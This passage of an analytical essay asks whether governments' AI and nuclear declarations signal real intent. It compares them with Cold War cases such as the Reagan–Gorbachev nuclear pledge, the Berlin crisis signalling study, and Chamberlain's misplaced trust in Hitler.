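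Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the AI summit declarations have no inspections, but they also contain no ban, so a government that signs one and races ahead has not broken its word. The Lima affirmation on nuclear weapons is closer to the convention because it concerns conduct inside secret military systems. If the United States or China broke it, outsiders might have to wait for a defector, as they did for 17 years after the convention was signed. Even open facilities can be hard to judge. Russia says it has no illegal programme today, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Western officials have doubts, and that any country with a large drug industry has equipment and expertise it could turn to weapons. A data centre that trains civilian AI models could similarly train military ones.

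### Does signing a treaty predict conduct?

The Soviet case could be an exception, so researchers have also compared many countries at once. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had promised, under an International Monetary Fund rule, not to restrict payments for ordinary trade tended to keep the promise. In 2005 Jana von Stein concluded that much of this apparent effect came from selection, because the governments that made the promise were already the ones likely to comply. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway examined the records of 166 countries and reported that governments that had ratified human-rights treaties often behaved no better than similar governments that had not, and that some behaved worse.

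As in the invented case of the spending minimum for AI testing, joining an agreement can be evidence of what a government already wants if mainly governments that intend to comply choose to join. The monetary promise worked this way because investors and the International Monetary Fund would notice if a government broke it. Few outsiders could check or punish a broken human-rights promise, so governments with very different intentions could all ratify the treaties. AI declarations are much more like the human-rights treaties, and they require less of governments.

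### "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought"

This sentence first appeared in a joint US–Soviet text in 1985, and governments have been repeating it since.

| Date | Who said it | What the speakers did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1982–84 | Ronald Reagan, alone | Built up American forces |
| November 1985 | The United States and the Soviet Union, at Geneva | Agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles |
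| January 2022 | The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France | Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later |
| November 2026 | The United States, China and Russia, at Shenzhen | The last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals had expired in February |

Reagan expressed the idea in a 1982 address, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. He used the words in his 1984 State of the Union address, the journalist Tom Ozimek reports. He was running for re-election that year, so a sceptic could have taken the sentence as reassurance for voters.

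Reagan's private record suggests that he meant it. In October 1983 he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. He recalled in his memoirs that some people at the Pentagon claimed a nuclear war was winnable, and that he thought they were crazy. Politicians can use memoirs to improve their reputations, but he wrote the diary entry three months before the speech, and not for a foreign audience. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. The talks failed over Reagan's plans for missile defence.

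The Geneva statement therefore did not mark a change in what Reagan believed about nuclear war, since he had been saying the same thing for three years. He changed his mind about the Soviet Union later. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) reports that in December 1985, a few weeks after Geneva, Reagan still said in public and in private that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. He began to revise that view in 1987. By the Moscow summit of May 1988, he was saying that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

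It is harder to tell whether the Soviet side meant the sentence when it signed, but its later conduct is consistent with having meant it. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted cuts in medium-range missiles that required the Soviets to give up more than the Americans, and in December 1988 he announced large cuts to Soviet conventional forces in Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. A leadership that expected to fight and win a nuclear war would have had good reason to keep the missiles. Economic weakness could also explain the cuts, and American intelligence favored that explanation at the time.

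Mint credits the Geneva statement with helping to create the conditions for the 1987 missile treaty and the 1991 strategic arms treaty. The statement did come before both treaties, but the same leaders also held four summits, and Yarhi-Milo gives those meetings much of the credit for Reagan's change of view. The statement may have been a by-product of a relationship that would have led to the treaties anyway.

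During these years Gorbachev's ministers were also hiding the germ-weapons programme. A government can be sincere about one danger while lying about another, which is a reason to judge its honesty separately on each.

In January 2022, the leaders of the five officially recognised nuclear powers repeated the sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and within days Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher alert. This did not strictly contradict the sentence. A leader who thinks a nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone may still threaten one, because the threat works only if others fear the disaster too. Almost any nuclear policy is therefore compatible with the sentence.

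In November 2025 Donald Trump confirmed plans to resume nuclear tests, and Putin told his ministries to prepare proposals for Russian ones, according to UNN's *Trump announced a possible nuclear disarmament plan*. China was building towards a projected 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to the Pentagon, cited by Ozimek. A year later the three leaders repeated the sentence at Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called the reaffirmation "positive" but said "We need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times.

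Repetition has made the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" much weaker evidence of what leaders believe. In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union, then adversaries, first endorsed it together. By 2026 it was a standard phrase, and a leader who privately thought a limited nuclear war winnable would have endorsed it almost as readily as one who didn't. The phrase may still help to keep the opposite view out of official speech, because other governments would want to know why if one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states refused to repeat it.

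The promise of human control over nuclear decisions could also become less informative with repetition. China had passed up two public chances to affirm it before Lima, so its agreement there gave observers new information. If China and the United States repeat the promise at every summit for the next decade, the later repetitions will add very little.

### Which Soviet signals did the White House believe?

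Reagan's case concerns one leader, but the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 left enough declassified documents for a statistical test. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, twice gave the Western powers an ultimatum over their presence in West Berlin, and in October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across the border between East and West Berlin. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, collected more than 18,000 documents from the crisis to find out which signals persuaded American officials that the Soviets would fight.

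The study drew private signals from 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting what Soviet officials had told American diplomats in private, and public signals from 10,715 translated broadcasts and press statements. It used 3,726 White House documents about Berlin to measure what American leaders thought. A search of *New York Times* reports found 91 hostile acts. In 81 of them, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports.

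They divided the documents into passages of about 300 words and sorted nearly 2,000 by hand, according to whether each expressed a Soviet willingness to use force or a perception of one. They trained a statistical model to sort the rest, then counted the passages by week and tested whether White House concern rose when there were more threats or hostile acts. In an average week, about 2.5 White House documents expressed such concern. The table gives their April 2018 draft's estimates of how much one more signal added to that number over the following weeks.

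| One more signal | Extra White House documents | Change from the average week |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile act | 0.37 | 15% |
| A private threat by a senior official | 0.21 | 8% |
| A public threat by a senior official | 0.04 | 2% |

Acts had the most effect and public threats the least, so little and so uncertain that it could have been zero. The usual theory of costly signals predicts a different order in a crisis. If threatening in public makes it harder for a leader to back down, public threats should have had at least as much effect as acts, and more than private threats.

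Katagiri and Min attribute this to noise. Officials who speak in public address voters, allies and rivals at once, so their statements vary more and are harder to read. In a private meeting, a diplomat can aim a message at one listener. They cite a historian who concluded from Soviet documents that Khrushchev's first public ultimatum, in November 1958, had been "ninety percent improvisation". Anyone who took it as carefully planned policy would have given it too much weight, although Moscow restated the terms in a diplomatic note later that month.

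Even a risky public signal can fail to convince its audience if they have another explanation for it. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Nixon's government raised the alert level of American forces worldwide to show the Soviet Union its resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

The study is a limited guide to AI declarations. It shows which signals American officials took seriously, not whether the Soviets meant them. It covers one crisis, and the signals were threats, whereas AI declarations warn about a danger that the signatories share. It also assumes that when threats and White House concern rose in the same week, the threats caused the concern. Its clearest lesson is that readers of summit declarations have only public statements, the kind of signal that moved the White House least,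 while diplomats learn from private talks and from what other governments do.

### Leaders trust meetings, and analysts count weapons

Yarhi-Milo studied the related question of what evidence governments use to judge a rival's long-term aims. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union, the Reagan administration's view of it during its second term, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

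She tested three explanations. Observers might rely on costly acts, such as withdrawing troops or signing an arms treaty, on the rival's military strength, or on whatever their own beliefs, jobs and experiences made vivid to them, which she calls selective attention. Selective attention fitted all three cases best. Reagan's second term should have been an easy case for the theory of costly acts, because Gorbachev made so many large concessions, but American officials interpreted the same concessions differently.

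| Observer | Main evidence | When their view of Soviet aims changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | Private meetings with Gorbachev; withdrawal from Afghanistan; reforms inside the Soviet Union | By mid-1988 |
| George Shultz, secretary of state | The same acts, and trust in Shevardnadze | By mid-1988 |
| Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary until 1987 | Gorbachev's commitment to communism | Never |
| US intelligence agencies | The number and quality of Soviet weapons | Mid-1989 |

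In September 1987 Shevardnadze privately assured Shultz that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz trusted him, and the withdrawal began the following May. But Shevardnadze was also one of the officials who concealed the germ-weapons programme, so his private assurances were reliable about Afghanistan but not about germ weapons. Shultz could verify the withdrawal by watching the troops, but he had no comparable way to check the laboratories.

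British leaders made the opposite mistake by trusting Hitler's assurances. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told his cabinet he was satisfied that Hitler would not break a promise made to him personally, though some ministers pointed to promises Hitler had already broken. Six months later German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, had judged Hitler more accurately since 1934, partly by reading what Hitler and his officials wrote and said to Germans.

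Yarhi-Milo examines what persuaded observers and does not try to settle whether they judged their rivals correctly, so the outcomes have to come from the historical record. That record supports caution about both sources of private evidence, leaders' personal impressions and intelligence agencies' weapon counts. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev was a better guide than the agencies' counts, but Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was a disaster. A meeting gives a leader a strong feeling about the other person without a reliable way to tell whether it is right. Trump's remark that Xi Jinping "seemed to like" the term "super intelligence" is a small example of this kind of evidence, and Scott Bessent's account of what Xi agreed to at Shenzhen may be another.

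Her findings also suggest that AI talks may do little to reassure a rival. If American intelligence agencies judge China by its chips and data centres, as they once judged the Soviet Union by its missiles, a sincere Chinese statement about human control will barely affect their estimates. Chinese analysts who count American chips would likewise discount American statements.

### Which past cases do the AI texts resemble?

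Historians often write about spectacular deceptions and famous turning points but seldom about a government that signed a mild text, believed it and did nothing unusual, so these cases can't show how often governments mean what they sign. They do show what accompanied the sincere statements and was missing from the false ones.

| What went with sincerity | Past case | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|
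| The same view in records for private use | Reagan's diary | Britain's internal AI risk register, which includes loss of control |
| Conduct that changed before the text | Nixon ended the US germ-weapons programme before the treaty | Joe Biden ordered companies to report safety tests two days before Bletchley |
| A break with the government's earlier line | Gorbachev accepted unequal missile cuts | France took the risks of frontier AI to the Security Council, 19 months after the Paris summit |
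| A real loss for the speaker | The Soviet Union destroyed missiles | The EU put legal duties on AI developers, most of them foreign |

None of the AI cases is as strong as the historical case it is compared with. The British register comes closest, but its ratings are secret. Biden's executive order on AI lasted only until his successor took office. France changed its words, which is weaker evidence than Gorbachev giving up weapons. The EU's duties are binding, but they fall mainly on American companies.

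Repeating a public claim in private was good evidence that the speaker believed it only when the speaker had no reason to deceive the listener. Reagan had nothing to gain by lying in his diary, but Hitler had a great deal to gain by lying to Chamberlain. So a British register that officials wrote for one another is better evidence than a confidential assurance from one government to a rival, even though neither was meant for the public.

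China is missing from the right-hand column because the strongest evidence about it, the safety framework, is a public text. Chinese officials may well have told one another in private that they share the fear of losing control, but the Soviet record is a reason not to assume this from the published text. Read cautiously, the framework shows what China's government is willing to say to its own companies and to foreigners. Records of private Party discussions of frontier AI would be much closer to the evidence historians have about Reagan, but no outsider has published any.
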